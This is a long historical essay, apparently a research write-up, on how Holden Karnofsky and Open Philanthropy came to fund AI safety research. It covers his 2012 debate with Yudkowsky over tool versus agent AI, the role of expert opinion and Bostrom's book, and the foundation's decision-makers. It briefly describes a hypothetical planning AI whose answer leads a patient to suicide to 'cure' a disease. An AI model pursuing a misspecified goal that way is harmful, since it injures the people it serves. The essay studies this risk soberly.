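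Supporters of the institute had told Karnofsky that people would build agents anyway, in a race for power. He replied that a programmer reckless enough to release an untested agent was unlikely to slow down and apply a theory of Friendliness, and that better security would do more good. His reply did not address more ordinary reasons for building agents, such as saving the user time, which Yudkowsky (2012) emphasized in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*. Programmers leave the human out whenever human advice is too slow or adds too little. For example, a car changes its fuel mix without the driver's approval, and high-frequency trading programs place orders automatically because waiting for a person would cost money.

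Yudkowsky also argued that a very capable tool would be harder to make safe than it sounds. A chess computer can recommend moving a pawn, but the full explanation is a search through billions of positions. Similarly, a planning system might output that a certain DNA sequence produces a protein that cures cancer, and no human could check. Rewarding the system for plans that people understand creates other problems. One reader had imagined asking such a system for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The system's answer is that the patient will certainly die soon, the patient commits suicide, and the disease is gone at no cost. The tool's designers must specify what a good answer is, which is much the same problem as specifying good goals for an agent, so both approaches would need the same specialists.

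Yudkowsky was less apologetic about the institute's failure to discuss tools. He said that many respectable researchers had proposed obvious solutions to the dangers of AI, but hardly any had proposed tools. He asked how Karnofsky could know, with 90% confidence, that 100 brilliant people would miss something fatal.

Karnofsky answered with a more concrete proposal based on AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal agent. Someone who found an efficient way to run AIXI could have it compute the best plan and print it in readable form. They could ask about the plan's consequences, keep adjusting the program until the plan looked safe, and only then carry it out. Yudkowsky replied that nobody would know what AIXI's models were about. AIXI considers an enormous range of programs that might predict its next observations, and one might represent the world as atoms while another used concepts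 no human would recognise. The programmers also couldn't give it a goal about the outside world, because the design can only maximise something about its own sensory data.

In this exchange, Yudkowsky showed that "just build a tool" did not yet amount to a design, and that Karnofsky had probably overestimated how natural the idea would seem to people in the field. But he did not show that an advanced AI must be an agent, and the exchange did not settle whether tools are safer.

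### The institute and its staff

The second half of the critique was about the institute itself. Karnofsky thought that a charity distributing bed nets could succeed by repeating what had worked before, but a donor to the Singularity Institute was betting mainly on its people. He saw little sign that they were exceptional. They claimed special insight into rationality but had few achievements outsiders would recognise, and they seemed to spend more time on blogging and rationality training than on AI. They also set few goals they could clearly fail to meet. In 2009 somebody had stolen $118,803 from the institute, 22% of that year's budget.

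Karnofsky also returned to the argument from tiny probabilities, which came mainly from the institute's supporters. He still considered it a form of Pascal's Mugging, and he pointed out that the institute's leaders rejected it too.

Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's new executive director, read a draft of the post and generally agreed that Karnofsky's complaints were either correct, especially about past competence, or mistaken for reasons the institute had never clearly explained. Karnofsky counted this response in the institute's favour. In the discussion under the post, Muehlhauser recalled that when he took the job and phoned the institute's advisers, most of them told him nobody there had ever asked for their advice before. He also described reforms already under way.

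In a longer reply that July, Muehlhauser defended the institute's record by citing Yudkowsky's essays on rationality, the annual conference and Yudkowsky's Harry Potter novel, which had attracted mathematicians and computer scientists. Karnofsky had enjoyed all three but did not think they were enough. He argued that when an organisation describes its mission very broadly, donors have fewer specific results to check, so its staff need to be more impressive.

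### What did the experts' silence mean?

In the Open Philanthropy essay, Karnofsky wrote that his most important change of mind was about an inference he had made in 2012. He had assumed that any very important subject has a community of experts with recognisable credentials, so experts on advanced AI had to exist. The institute's staff did not seem to be those experts, and the people who did seem to be were not endorsing its arguments. The simplest explanation, he thought, was that these people had strong counterarguments and couldn't be bothered to reply.

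The older texts only partly support this. In 2011 Karnofsky had also heard disagreement from people he knew, so he was not relying on silence alone. In the 2012 critique he drew a milder conclusion from the lack of endorsements, writing that the institute ought to have won more impressive supporters if it had argued its case well. This was a criticism of how well the staff argued, and they could have argued badly and still been right. He may well have believed in a hidden rebuttal too, but his clearest statement of that belief comes from 2016.

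How much anyone should conclude from experts' silence depends on whether they have looked at the question. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that someone starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that a strong counterargument exists. Experts who have examined the question will decline to endorse the worry 90% of the time if the counterargument exists, and 10% of the time if it doesn't. In that case their silence raises the 50% to 90%. Now suppose there is an 80% chance that the experts never examined the question, and so would have been silent anyway. The probability of silence is then 98% if the counterargument exists and 82% if it doesn't, and the chance that it exists becomes

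0.98 / (0.98 + 0.82) ≈ 0.54

or 54%, hardly more than before. Much of what Karnofsky learned about AI risk over the next three years was evidence about whether the experts had looked.

### San Francisco and a conversation with MIRI

Karnofsky moved to San Francisco in 2013 and began to meet more people who worked on AI professionally. They gave him the impression that their colleagues were mostly uninterested in the institute's concerns, or afraid of seeming unserious if they discussed them, and did not necessarily have concrete reasons to dismiss the risk. The people he had mentioned in 2011, by contrast, had given reasons. His later impression would help to explain the silence, but it is thin evidence, because he formed it secondhand, through friends, and wrote it down three years later.

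On 16 January 2014 Karnofsky met Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky to discuss existential risk (*conversation between Luke Muehlhauser, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and Holden Karnofsky, about existential risk*, 2014). They used the term to mean a risk that could wipe out humanity or permanently prevent it from reaching its potential. Karnofsky drew a curve of living standards and human control over the environment, flat for most of history and then rising steeply after the Industrial Revolution. He said nobody fully understood why it had risen, so nobody could be sure it would recover from a severe shock. He therefore thought a disaster that left most people alive might be about as frightening as extinction, and he saw little point in separating the two.

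Yudkowsky objected that a disaster with a 90% chance of ending humanity's prospects is 90 times worse, in this respect, than one with a 1% chance. Karnofsky accepted the arithmetic but thought the guesses were too rough for it to be much use. He also thought existential risks in general had very low probabilities, though he expected his hosts to call AI a special case. Yudkowsky suggested that people who worried about such risks expected the future to depend on something unlike anything happening yet, such as an AI that improves itself and comes "out of left field". Karnofsky agreed that this could happen.

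Karnofsky later credited this meeting with changing his view of how people at MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute reasoned. He realised that they did not usually rely on tiny probabilities, and that they expected to give positive arguments for chances of at least 1% or 10%. But Murray's group had already told him in 2011 that they rejected Pascal's Mugging, and he had repeated this in 2012. The meeting may have made him believe it, or shown him that they could defend their numbers. He learned nothing from it about what mainstream AI researchers thought.

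### Three interviews and a book

GiveWell's staff asked Mitchell, Russell and Dietterich that question in interviews between February and April 2014. Three professors are a small sample. According to Open Philanthropy, Russell also advised the Cambridge centre that studies extinction risks, so he had probably thought about the subject more than most.

Karnofsky's note of June 2014 is the strongest support for his later account. In it he guessed that researchers were neglecting something useful, so he was asking the right question two years before he wrote the essay. The note also shows that he was already leaning towards the cause before the event he called his "most dramatic update".

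That event was the publication of *Superintelligence* in July 2014, and the reaction to it. In the book, Nick Bostrom argues that AI might go quickly from roughly human ability to far beyond it, and that such a machine could pursue badly chosen goals at humanity's expense. Karnofsky had skimmed the book before it came out. He thought it made much the same case as MIRI, only more clearly and carefully, and he would have predicted that AI researchers would ignore or pan it.

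The book received a lot of favourable attention, including from public figures. Russell publicly agreed that giving machines the right values was a problem. Friends who worked in AI told Karnofsky that many of the book's points were new to their colleagues, which suggests that the colleagues hadn't considered and rejected them. He also saw no AI researcher criticise the book by distinguishing tools from agents, which in 2012 had been his best guess at the experts' unspoken objection.

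The staff also looked for better objections. Open Philanthropy recommended a discussion of the book on Edge.org as broadly representative of the arguments against worrying, but found those arguments largely unconvincing. The staff agreed with Russell that many critics had misunderstood the concern. The critics described conscious machines with hostile emotions, while Bostrom feared a machine that would do what its programmers had specified even if they had specified the wrong thing.

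This was much better evidence than friends' impressions, since anyone could read the book and its critics. But praise from public figures is weak evidence of expert opinion, and a short contribution to a website may not be a researcher's best argument. The staff themselves also judged the objections, and Karnofsky, at least, already expected to find them weak.

Russell's interest should not have been a complete surprise either. In 2012 Yudkowsky had pointed out that the leading AI textbook, which Russell co-wrote, had three and a half pages on Friendly AI and the risks of AI. Karnofsky could have followed this up then, two years earlier than he did.

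After the Puerto Rico conference in January 2015, Karnofsky considered his earlier guess that there were strong hidden counterarguments "falsified". He did not regard the open letter as a clear endorsement of Bostrom, because its wording was broad, and he relied partly on reports from people who had attended. This part of the 2016 essay closely matches the project's March 2015 update. But "falsified" is too strong, because people who think a worry is silly are less likely to attend a conference about it.

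### Other reasons

Karnofsky listed several secondary influences, including the first successes of deep learning (software that learns from large amounts of data through many layers of simple calculations), which made him less confident about tools. He had expected people to be able to inspect an AI's reasoning, but the new systems were extremely hard to interpret. Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to earn rewards, looked like a faster route to a useful agent than to a useful tool. Unlike the experts' silence, these developments were directly relevant to how dangerous AI might be. Later developments have supported his reasoning. AI companies now sell agents that carry out long tasks on their own, often using the same models that answer questions in a chat window, and nobody can fully explain how those models reach their answers.

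MIRI had become better run and more focused, which addressed some of Karnofsky's complaints from 2012. During 2015 he also came to expect powerful AI sooner.

Karnofsky also changed his mind more broadly about what kinds of project succeed. In 2007 he believed that people rarely achieve much by reasoning alone and need to try things, see what happens and adjust. Research for GiveWell Labs weakened this belief. A survey of 100 claimed successes in the history of philanthropy turned up more impressive cases than he expected, and many had gone roughly as the funders planned. He was also impressed by Jeremy Bentham, the 18th- and 19th-century philosopher who used simple logic to reach conclusions that many people found repugnant, and supported equal rights for women and an end to slavery. Arguments for AI risk had a similar form. When Karnofsky tried such arguments on friends, the general response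 was that they seemed "crazy in a way that's hard to refute explicitly."

Bentham's example is a little worrying as evidence because people remember him partly for views that later generations came to share, and have forgotten most of the thinkers whose simple logic led to foolish conclusions. Karnofsky recognised this kind of bias but thought it could not explain everything he had read.

He had also come to think much better of effective altruists. Several of their organisations had lasted longer than he expected, and causes they already liked, including farm animal welfare and biosecurity, often did well on the project's three tests. One of the biggest reasons was AI risk, which he had seen as a strange obsession and now thought might be an early insight.

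This reasoning is partly circular. Karnofsky trusted the community more because it had worried about AI early, and he took its arguments about AI more seriously because he trusted it. He acknowledged that his changes of mind had reinforced one another. But if he counted the same evidence twice, he would have ended up more confident than it justified.

### Had the experts simply not looked?

Karnofsky was probably right on the narrow question. If AI researchers had a well-known and decisive argument against the worry, somebody should have produced it when Bostrom's book became famous. Most of the 25 researchers the project's staff spoke to in 2016 had not spent much time on the subject. Karnofsky concluded that no academic field was the obvious place to find experts on AI risk, since it combined technical and social problems that belonged to no branch of computer science. He knew of nobody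 who had clearly thought about it more than Bostrom and the relevant people at MIRI.

But learning that the experts haven't looked only removes a reason for doubt. In the numerical example, it brings the chance of a strong counterargument back down from 90% to roughly the original 50%. To become more confident in the arguments, Karnofsky had to judge them himself, which he had felt unqualified to do in 2007, or trust the people who had studied them longest. Most of those people had chosen the subject because they were already worried. Sceptics are unlikely to spend ten years on a problem they think is imaginary, so a field like this will look more united than it would if researchers were assigned to it at random.

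Good counterarguments may also take years to appear. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, observed that studies of very advanced AI had usually pictured it as a single rational agent. He proposed instead thinking of general intelligence as a comprehensive set of AI services. His argument differs from Karnofsky's but challenges the same assumption. The Future of Humanity Institute, part of the small community already studying the risk, published this serious objection seven years after Karnofsky's critique.

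Karnofsky concluded from the episode that he should, in general, be less inclined to treat a lack of expert endorsements as proof that an argument was wrong, and quicker to investigate strange ideas that were getting attention from effective altruists. He still did not want to act on an argument merely because it seemed logical. This is a reasonable correction to his old rule, but it rests largely on one case, and in 2016 nobody could tell whether that case had been a success.

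### A new circle of friends

Karnofsky expected people to ask whether he had changed his mind simply because he had changed his friends. In the Open Philanthropy essay he wrote that his social circle was a factor, "though a relatively minor one". He shared a house with Beckstead, who had much closer ties to effective altruists, and learned some people's views through him. His other housemates were sympathetic to the movement but not closely involved. He otherwise had little social contact with its members, but a fair amount of professional contact, because many of the project's staff belonged to it.

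The history gives him some support. He had known people in this community since 2007 and liked them and their way of arguing, but he rejected their main conclusion for years. He suspected that he liked their arguments because they communicated the way he did, and he deliberately tried to become more like people with conventional achievements. In 2012 he criticised their leading organisation at length on their own forum. If friendship alone could have persuaded him, it probably would have done so earlier. The events he cited from 2014 and 2015 were mostly public, and they would have been evidence regardless of who his housemates were.

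Moving to San Francisco brought Karnofsky closer to AI researchers and effective altruists at about the same time, so the two influences are hard to separate. Some of his evidence about what AI researchers believed also came from friends. People may not notice how their social circle affects which arguments seem worth reconsidering and which critics seem to have missed the point. Karnofsky asked himself whether stubbornness or a wish to avoid low-status people had kept him from changing his mind sooner. He honestly reported that it did not feel that way, but introspection is a weak test of such motives.

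Berger knew about the same interviews as Karnofsky, and in June 2014 he was still inclined to defer to the researchers who were unconcerned. The evidence available by then left room for two careful people to disagree. Stronger evidence came later that year, and it explains fairly well why Karnofsky stopped believing that the experts had a rebuttal. It doesn't explain as well why he came to see effective altruists as the best people to consult instead, and his circle may have influenced that view more than he thought. He wrote that readers who still held his old views were not necessarily unreasonable, and that his new ones might be just as flawed.

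## How many people had to be persuaded?

So few people decided what Good Ventures paid for that one person's change of mind at the Open Philanthropy Project could redirect millions of dollars. Such a change might have made little difference at a foundation with a large board and a separate staff for every field. The number of people who had to be persuaded depends on what one counts. The project's first grant for work on AI risk, in August 2015, needed formal consent from one to three people. Three people, or possibly four, could probably have kept the project out of the field by firmly opposing it. They relied on the judgement of four to about a dozen others.

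### Formal consent

Tuna had to approve the $1,186,000 grant for the Future of Life Institute's research competition. Karnofsky probably had to as well, although the earliest published rule requiring both their approvals dates from 2016. Good Ventures' board may also have voted on the grant, since by then Tuna was sending the board the largest grants for approval. This one was smaller than the $3–5 million grants Good Ventures had made in 2014, but larger than most. If the board did vote, Moskovitz presumably had a say.

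The most likely number of people who had to be persuaded is therefore two, and it stayed at two as the sums grew. Karnofsky later told Wiblin and Harris (2018), in *The world’s most intellectual foundation is hiring*, that a programme officer would write up each proposed grant, with numerical predictions and the best case against it, and that he and Tuna would then review it. The project tried to have as few decision-makers and veto points as possible. By then it was giving away $100–200 million a year, compared with about $8 million in 2014.

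Adopting a cause was less formal than making a grant. The staff added AI risk to their list of priorities in March 2015, and no published rule required either organisation's board to vote first.

### Who could have stopped it?

People can also block a decision without having a formal vote. Suppose each of the five people closest to the project had, in turn, firmly opposed any work on AI risk.

Tuna's opposition would have been decisive. She could refuse any grant, and nobody at GiveWell could appeal.

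Moskovitz almost certainly could have stopped it too, because the fortune was his. In a forum comment after the crypto exchange FTX collapsed in 2022, he described dividing the money between broad areas as one of the few decisions that "the 4 of us" had always made together. The other three were Tuna and, presumably, Karnofsky and Berger. On most other matters he largely deferred to the staff. It is unclear how far back "always" goes, since Berger was one of several researchers in the early years. But if Moskovitz had a say in how much went to global catastrophic risks, he could have kept that amount at zero.

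Karnofsky ran the project, and its staff worked on what he thought was worth their time. Tuna had the authority to pay for AI research without him, but she had no research staff of her own and had chosen GiveWell so that somebody else would do this kind of evaluation. She probably would not have entered such an obscure field against the advice of the person she relied on most.

It is unclear whether Hassenfeld had to be persuaded. He was Karnofsky's equal at GiveWell until 2017, and by 2015 both of them had to approve any new hire. He could therefore have refused to hire specialists for the cause, though he had no known power to block a grant. He had commented on a draft of Karnofsky's 2012 critique of the Singularity Institute, but his own view of AI risk in these years is not on record.

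Berger probably could not have stopped the project from taking up AI risk. In June 2014 he disagreed publicly with Karnofsky about AI's importance, and the project took up the cause anyway nine months later. This evidence is imperfect, because Berger's doubts were mild, he never said the project should stay out of the field, and by October he was working only on US policy.

Tuna, Moskovitz and Karnofsky could each have blocked the cause, and Hassenfeld might have been able to. Only Karnofsky left a detailed account of being persuaded. Moskovitz remembers being unpersuaded, and Tuna doesn't seem to have explained her reasons in public before 2016.

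### What the donors thought about AI

The couple invested in AI development three years before their foundation made a grant for AI safety. Vicarious (2012), a young company trying to write software that learned as the human brain does, announced on 21 August that it had raised $15 million. The lead investor was Good Ventures LLC, a for-profit firm that Moskovitz had set up separately from the couple's two charities. The firm promised to donate all its earnings to the Good Ventures Foundation. Moskovitz joined Vicarious's board. GiveWell and Good Ventures had announced their partnership less than eight weeks earlier, but nothing suggests that GiveWell advised on the investment.

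Moskovitz was interested in AI before the partnership began. The Next Web's *AI-focused Vicarious lands $15m from Dustin Moskovitz, others* (2012) reported that he had also taken part in Vicarious's previous funding round, which Founders Fund led. Peter Thiel, who had been one of the Singularity Institute's largest donors, was a partner at Founders Fund. So Moskovitz had business connections to at least one person who had funded work on AI risk, and could have come across the idea without GiveWell.

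The company did not say how much of the $15 million came from Good Ventures. Even if it was only a third, the couple would have invested more than four times as much in Vicarious as their foundation gave to the Future of Life Institute in 2015.

In the announcement, Moskovitz spoke only of benefits. He thought Vicarious's technology could improve everybody's life and transform every industry, and that even what the company built along the way would have an immense effect. Tuna's comment was a little different: "It's essential that the right people bring this technology into the world." She may have been worried about what the wrong people might do with it. It could equally have been a compliment of the kind investors give founders, and she went on to praise the two men who ran the company. She had read a draft of Karnofsky's critique that spring, so she had at least come across the arguments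 about danger.

Thirteen years later, in Stratechery's *An Interview with Asana Founder Dustin Moskovitz about AI, SaaS, and Safety*, Moskovitz said that AI risk was a big deal to effective altruists when he and Tuna first donated to their causes, but that he was dismissive. He remembers thinking, "That's sci-fi." He assumed that developers would keep a powerful AI disconnected from the internet and switch it off if something went wrong. He now considers this very naive, because connecting AI to the internet was one of the first things developers did.

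He doesn't say when he stopped being dismissive, but he says he was still pessimistic about the technology when the AI company OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in 2019. He thought that such models couldn't do mathematics and would never scale. He later reviewed predictions of this kind and found that he had been completely wrong. He may have accepted the risk before he changed his mind about the models, since one can worry about AI without expecting much from language models. But his foundation had already made AI risk a major priority in 2016, and he evidently did not yet expect powerful AI soon.

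Moskovitz was speaking from memory, and people often exaggerate their earlier doubts when they describe a change of mind. But his account fits the 2012 announcement, in which he treated AI as a very promising technology and mentioned no danger. It also fits his habit of deferring to the staff.

There is less evidence about Tuna. By late 2014, AI was one of hundreds of entries on a list of possible causes that she had started in 2011. Cha sums up the AI question as whose job it is to think about what happens if computers become self-aware. Those may not be Tuna's words, and the staff were not mainly worried about self-awareness. Tuna said she wanted to consider people who will be alive in the future, which is one of the usual reasons for working on such risks. She also described Moskovitz as naturally more willing to take risks than she was, and said she tried to resist her own caution.

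The 2015 grant went through, so by then Tuna must have thought the work worth funding. It is unknown whether she thought AI was likely to be dangerous or simply trusted Karnofsky and his staff to make a sensible bet. Three people, or possibly four, had to be persuaded not to object, but only one may have had to believe the argument.

### Whose judgement did they rely on?

Nine people outside the project's leadership are on record as having advised it or answered its questions about AI or catastrophic risk before the first grant.

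| Person | Position at the time | Role and dates |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Science adviser to the project; at the technology company Baidu's AI lab by 2015 | Helped with GiveWell's 2011 post on expected value; commented on the 2012 critique; met MIRI with Karnofsky in 2013; helped to review research proposals in 2015 |
| Jacob Steinhardt | Science adviser to the project; doctoral student at Stanford | Met MIRI with Karnofsky in 2013; attended the Puerto Rico conference in January 2015 |
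| Carl Shulman | Worked with the Singularity Institute by 2011; research associate at the Future of Humanity Institute by 2014 | Knew Karnofsky from about 2007; gave an interview on catastrophic risks by June 2014 |
| Nick Beckstead | Former GiveWell employee, then at the Future of Humanity Institute | Debated AI risk with Karnofsky in 2010; did contract research in 2014; joined the staff that December; took part in the 2015 grant decision |
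| Tom Mitchell | Computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon | Interview, 19 February 2014 |
| Stuart Russell | Computer scientist at Berkeley | Interview, 28 February 2014 |
| Tom Dietterich | Computer scientist at Oregon State | Interview, 28 April 2014 |
| Seth Baum | Head of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute | Interview on catastrophic risks by June 2014 |
| Nick Bostrom | Head of the Future of Humanity Institute | Interview during the project's work on catastrophic risks |

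Amodei, Steinhardt, Shulman and Beckstead had by far the most contact with the project, so four is a fair minimum. Karnofsky also consulted unnamed friends who worked in machine learning, and they would bring the total to perhaps a dozen. By May 2016, before the project made its first large grant in the field, the staff had spoken to about 25 other researchers.

Amodei and Steinhardt were also young for the role. In October 2014 Karnofsky described the project's science advisers as a small junior team helping him explore scientific research in general. They still influenced how the project saw AI. Amodei suggested that if one country expected another to make a leap in AI, this could upset the balance of nuclear deterrence, and that such a risk might be among the most serious and least studied. Steinhardt worried that people might lose the ability to understand or correct the automated systems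 that run an economy or a government. Open Philanthropy included both points in its 2015 study of the cause. It noted that MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute had not concentrated on dangers like the one Amodei described, so the advisers were not just repeating those organisations' arguments.

Shulman's influence was more personal. In his 2016 Open Philanthropy essay, Karnofsky wrote that Shulman's reasoning particularly impressed him because Shulman knew a great deal and read research as critically as GiveWell did. Beckstead began as an outside critic and became a colleague and housemate. He had been arguing for this kind of giving since 2010, so he is the clearest case of someone who had a settled view before helping to make the decision.

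Several of the nine had ties to one another or to the study of catastrophic risk, so their views were not independent. Shulman, Beckstead and Bostrom all worked at or with the Future of Humanity Institute. Baum ran an organisation devoted to catastrophic risks, and Russell advised a Cambridge centre that studied extinction. Only Mitchell and Dietterich were senior computer scientists with no obvious prior stake in the subject. As Berger had noted, most of the people the staff could find who compared such risks also had ties to effective altruism. The staff therefore heard from few people likely to disagree.

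Two of the three computer scientists, Russell and Dietterich, each later led a project that won money in the competition Good Ventures helped to fund, according to GiveWell. The staff had interviewed them about a year before the competition was announced, so the prospect of this money can't have influenced their answers.

### Few people, but not quickly

The decision was slow even though few people had to be persuaded. Karnofsky first heard the arguments in 2007, and Good Ventures made its first AI grant in 2015. Elon Musk acted much faster. By 15 January 2015, within weeks of the Puerto Rico conference, he had promised $10 million to the Future of Life Institute for research on keeping AI beneficial to humanity. Good Ventures added about an eighth of that sum seven months later.

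Musk was giving his own money and had to persuade only himself. Karnofsky had to satisfy himself and at least one other person, and he had set up a research process that was meant to be slow. A small group can decide quickly, but one member can also delay the decision for years.

Karnofsky's doubts could have kept Good Ventures' money out of the field for only about three of the eight years, from June 2012 to August 2015. In 2007 he had no grant money to hold back. GiveWell Labs received its first promised $1 million in 2011, and the partnership with Good Ventures began in 2012. He was also under little pressure to decide until about 2011, when readers began asking him more often about donating to the Singularity Institute. He then started to study its ideas more seriously, though still mostly in his own time.

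Karnofsky's doubts do not explain all of that delay either. The project made no large commitment to any catastrophic risk in those years, including biosecurity, which the staff consistently ranked first. In March 2015 Open Philanthropy was still looking for somebody to work on biosecurity full time. Even if Karnofsky had believed in AI risk from the start, he would still have had too few staff and an unfinished method for choosing causes.

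The amount at stake was also fairly small. MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute spent about $2.2 million a year between them. Doubling both budgets for three years would have cost Good Ventures about $6.6 million, roughly 1% of what the project had given to the field by 2025. Early money may have been worth more per dollar, since it could have paid to train the people the field later lacked. But in 2012 Karnofsky thought MIRI was badly run, and he might have been right that a large grant would have done little good.

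### What if the couple had chosen another adviser?

Moskovitz wrote that the couple's giving would have looked very different without Karnofsky, especially in farm animal welfare and AI, causes "that other advisors likely wouldn't have mentioned". He also thanked someone he called Daniela for luring Karnofsky to San Francisco for their first meeting, which suggests that the partnership depended partly on her persuading him to make the trip. She was almost certainly Daniela Amodei, Dario's sister and later a co-founder of Anthropic.

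It was a compliment to a colleague, so some exaggeration is likely, but other evidence supports it. Most people told Tuna to follow her passions, and in 2018 Karnofsky said experienced foundations commonly gave new donors the same advice. When GiveWell looked at 82 foundations in 2012, it found none working on AI risk. Tuna's other contacts included Laura Arrillaga-Andreessen, a Stanford lecturer on philanthropy who had advised many technology billionaires. There's no sign that any of these contacts suggested AI risk to Tuna.

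Moskovitz's own history is the best evidence that exposure to the argument was not enough. He sat on the board of an AI company, which he later described on the EA Forum as "a pure lab for most of its life", and he knew that effective altruists were worried about AI, but he still dismissed the concern. He needed an adviser who would study it for years and was willing to recommend a grant.

He might have been persuaded eventually anyway. He told Stratechery that watching AI develop over the previous five years, from about 2020, had convinced him that he had to focus on it. With a conventional adviser, the couple might therefore have started funding AI safety around 2020 instead of 2015. This is a guess, because by 2020 he had also spent years hearing about AI from his own staff.

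### What if GiveWell Labs had only its first $1 million?

Karnofsky could have changed his mind about AI without Good Ventures, since Bostrom's book and the conference were available to donors of any size, but he could not have done much about it. A million dollars would not have covered the grant to the Future of Life Institute, even if GiveWell Labs had spent nothing else. A million is less than a fifth of the $5.5 million for Russell's centre at Berkeley, and less than 0.2% of the $580 million that the project had given to the field by 2025.

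The Future of Life Institute's competition would still have taken place without Good Ventures' contribution. It awarded a little over $7 million to 37 projects, an average of about $194,000 each, so without that money it might have supported about six fewer.

Without Tuna and Moskovitz, GiveWell might have found another rich donor. Mike Krieger, a co-founder of Instagram, and his wife Kaitlyn had joined the project by 2016, according to *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence*. But Tuna and Moskovitz's money had already helped to build the organisation they joined. If GiveWell had still depended on smaller donors, it would have had less reason to study speculative causes.

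This is the most secure of the counterfactuals because it rests on arithmetic. Karnofsky's opinion became important to the field because a very large fortune backed it.

### What if Karnofsky had stayed unconvinced?

The project would probably have waited longer. Berger was inclined to defer to the AI researchers who were unconcerned, and Moskovitz thought the danger was science fiction. Of the project's leaders, only Karnofsky is known to have argued in 2014 that AI should rank higher.

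But others could also have pressed the case. Beckstead joined the staff in December 2014, Lempel was in charge of work on catastrophic risks, and Amodei was reading proposals. They would all have seen the reaction to Bostrom's book and the open letter from Puerto Rico. Lempel or Beckstead could have recommended a small grant as a way to learn about the field, and Karnofsky might have allowed it even if he were sceptical, since he had proposed making $100,000 grants for that purpose.

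It is much harder to imagine a sceptical Karnofsky allowing what happened in 2016. Senior staff time was the scarcest resource that year, and he committed more of it to AI than to any other cause. Much of that time was his own. He could hardly have done this without believing in the cause, and nobody else on the staff had the standing to make that commitment in his place.

It is unclear how long the delay would have lasted. Berger went on funding AI safety after he became chief executive, and Moskovitz changed his mind too, which suggests that a permanent refusal was unlikely. A delay of several years is plausible. However, it was mainly public events that changed Karnofsky's mind, and he would have had to ignore a good deal to keep his 2012 view, which is slight evidence for a shorter delay.

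### Would other funders have acted anyway?

Good Ventures was not the only possible source of money for AI safety. Musk responded to the same events as Karnofsky, and gave far more, sooner. Even by September 2016, after the grant to Russell's centre, the project had given the field only about $7.5 million, less than Musk had promised in a single gift.

In 2015 Karnofsky worried that the project's help might be unnecessary. If the book and the conference had convinced him, they might have convinced other rich people at the same time, and the field would no longer be neglected. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety* gives this some support, listing the founding that year of OpenAI, which Musk supported, and of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a research centre in Cambridge.

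But the rush of new donors did not continue. By May 2016 Musk had shifted his attention and a good deal of his money to OpenAI, which was trying to build advanced AI as well as make it safe. Karnofsky knew of no other private funder of similar size who was focusing on the risks. Some individual donors were interested, but they gave less or cared about different parts of the problem, and government agencies worked under heavy constraints. Thiel appears to have made his last donation in the field in 2015.

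Karnofsky had an incentive to find the field neglected, since he was arguing that his own project should enter it. But his staff had surveyed the other funders carefully, and nobody seems to have named a large one they missed. Later donors, such as the Survival and Flourishing Fund, show that more money would have come eventually. Some donors may also have given less because Good Ventures was already giving, or more because its grants had made the field respectable, and there is no good way to measure either effect.

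Other donors would probably have sustained a small field after 2015, and Musk's gift would have paid for most of the first competition. There is much less evidence that anyone else would have given steadily on the scale that Good Ventures did over the next few years.

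## Does deciding with few approvals lead to better choices?

Karnofsky thought so, at least for the kind of giving the Open Philanthropy Project did. A Good Ventures grant generally needed two approvals, Tuna's and his own, and he defended this arrangement in a 2016 Open Philanthropy essay on what he called hits-based giving. A funder who gives this way backs many projects that will probably fail, hoping that a few enormous successes will make up for the failures.

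### Betting on hits

Karnofsky compared two imaginary grants of $1 million. One is certain to prevent 500 early deaths. The other has a 90% chance of achieving nothing and a 10% chance of preventing 5,000. Both prevent 500 deaths on average, so he considered them equally promising. He was willing to support work that was more than 90% likely to fail if success would do enough good.

Five years earlier he had warned donors not to take expected values literally. The two positions are compatible, because the warning was about estimates with very large errors, and he now hoped to employ people who knew a field well enough to estimate more accurately. The case for hits therefore depends heavily on how good their judgement is.

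Karnofsky had a few reasons to think that the best giving would often be risky. The Rockefeller Foundation paid for research on farming in poor countries that helped start the Green Revolution, which is often credited with saving over a billion people from starvation. Katharine McCormick, an heiress and feminist, was reportedly the only funder of crucial early research on the contraceptive pill. Foundations also don't have to make a profit or justify themselves to a wide public, so they can tolerate failures that would embarrass a government. Venture capitalists, who invest in young companies, make most of their money from a few successes. The historical examples are weaker evidence than they look, since people remember the gambles that succeeded. Karnofsky acknowledged this in a footnote, but thought there had been too few prominent philanthropists for luck to explain all the successes.

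He concluded that the project should give up several rules that make sense elsewhere: insisting on strong evidence, deferring to expert opinion, avoiding controversy and expecting to justify every grant convincingly in writing. He also wanted as few people as possible to set strategy and make decisions. He argued that when many people with different views compromise, they will probably reach a reasonable decision but are unlikely to reach an extraordinary one, because the best ideas often rest on knowledge that is hard to pass on. Ideally, the person who knew the most about a field would largely determine its grants. For farm animal welfare, that person was Lewis Bollard, a programme officer on the project.

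### Projects, people and processes

A year later, in *Projects, People and Processes*, Karnofsky (2017) compared three ways for a donor to delegate, using a grant for research on new malaria treatments as his example.

In a project-based approach, a programme officer finds the research and tries to convince the donor that it will succeed. Donors find this reassuring, but they usually know much less than the officer, who may recommend whatever is easiest to explain. In a people-based approach, the donor trusts the officer and pays without knowing the details. The person who knows most then makes the decision, but may favour friends. Karnofsky knew of no quick way to tell whom to trust, and thought the only good test was to work with someone for a long time.

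At the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US government funder of medical research, reviewers score each proposal against fixed criteria, and the agency combines their scores. This limits favouritism, but applicants learn to write for the criteria, decisions are slow, and an idea that one reviewer loves can be rejected because other reviewers' scores lower its average.

Karnofsky preferred to trust people and ask enough questions about individual projects to check that they deserved it. This was the purpose of the 50/40/10 rule. If he and Tuna liked the half of an officer's grants that they understood well, they had some reason to trust the officer on the rest. But an officer who chose well among projects that generalists can follow might still choose badly among the ones they can't.

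### A model of good and bad projects

The economists Sah and Stiglitz (1986), in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, compared two ways of organising people who make mistakes. In a hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if two reviewers approve it in turn. In a polyarchy, the reviewers act separately, and a project that one rejects can still go to the other. If the reviewers are equally good in both systems, a polyarchy accepts more good projects and more bad ones. Which system is better depends on how common good projects are and how much people gain from a success or lose from a failure.

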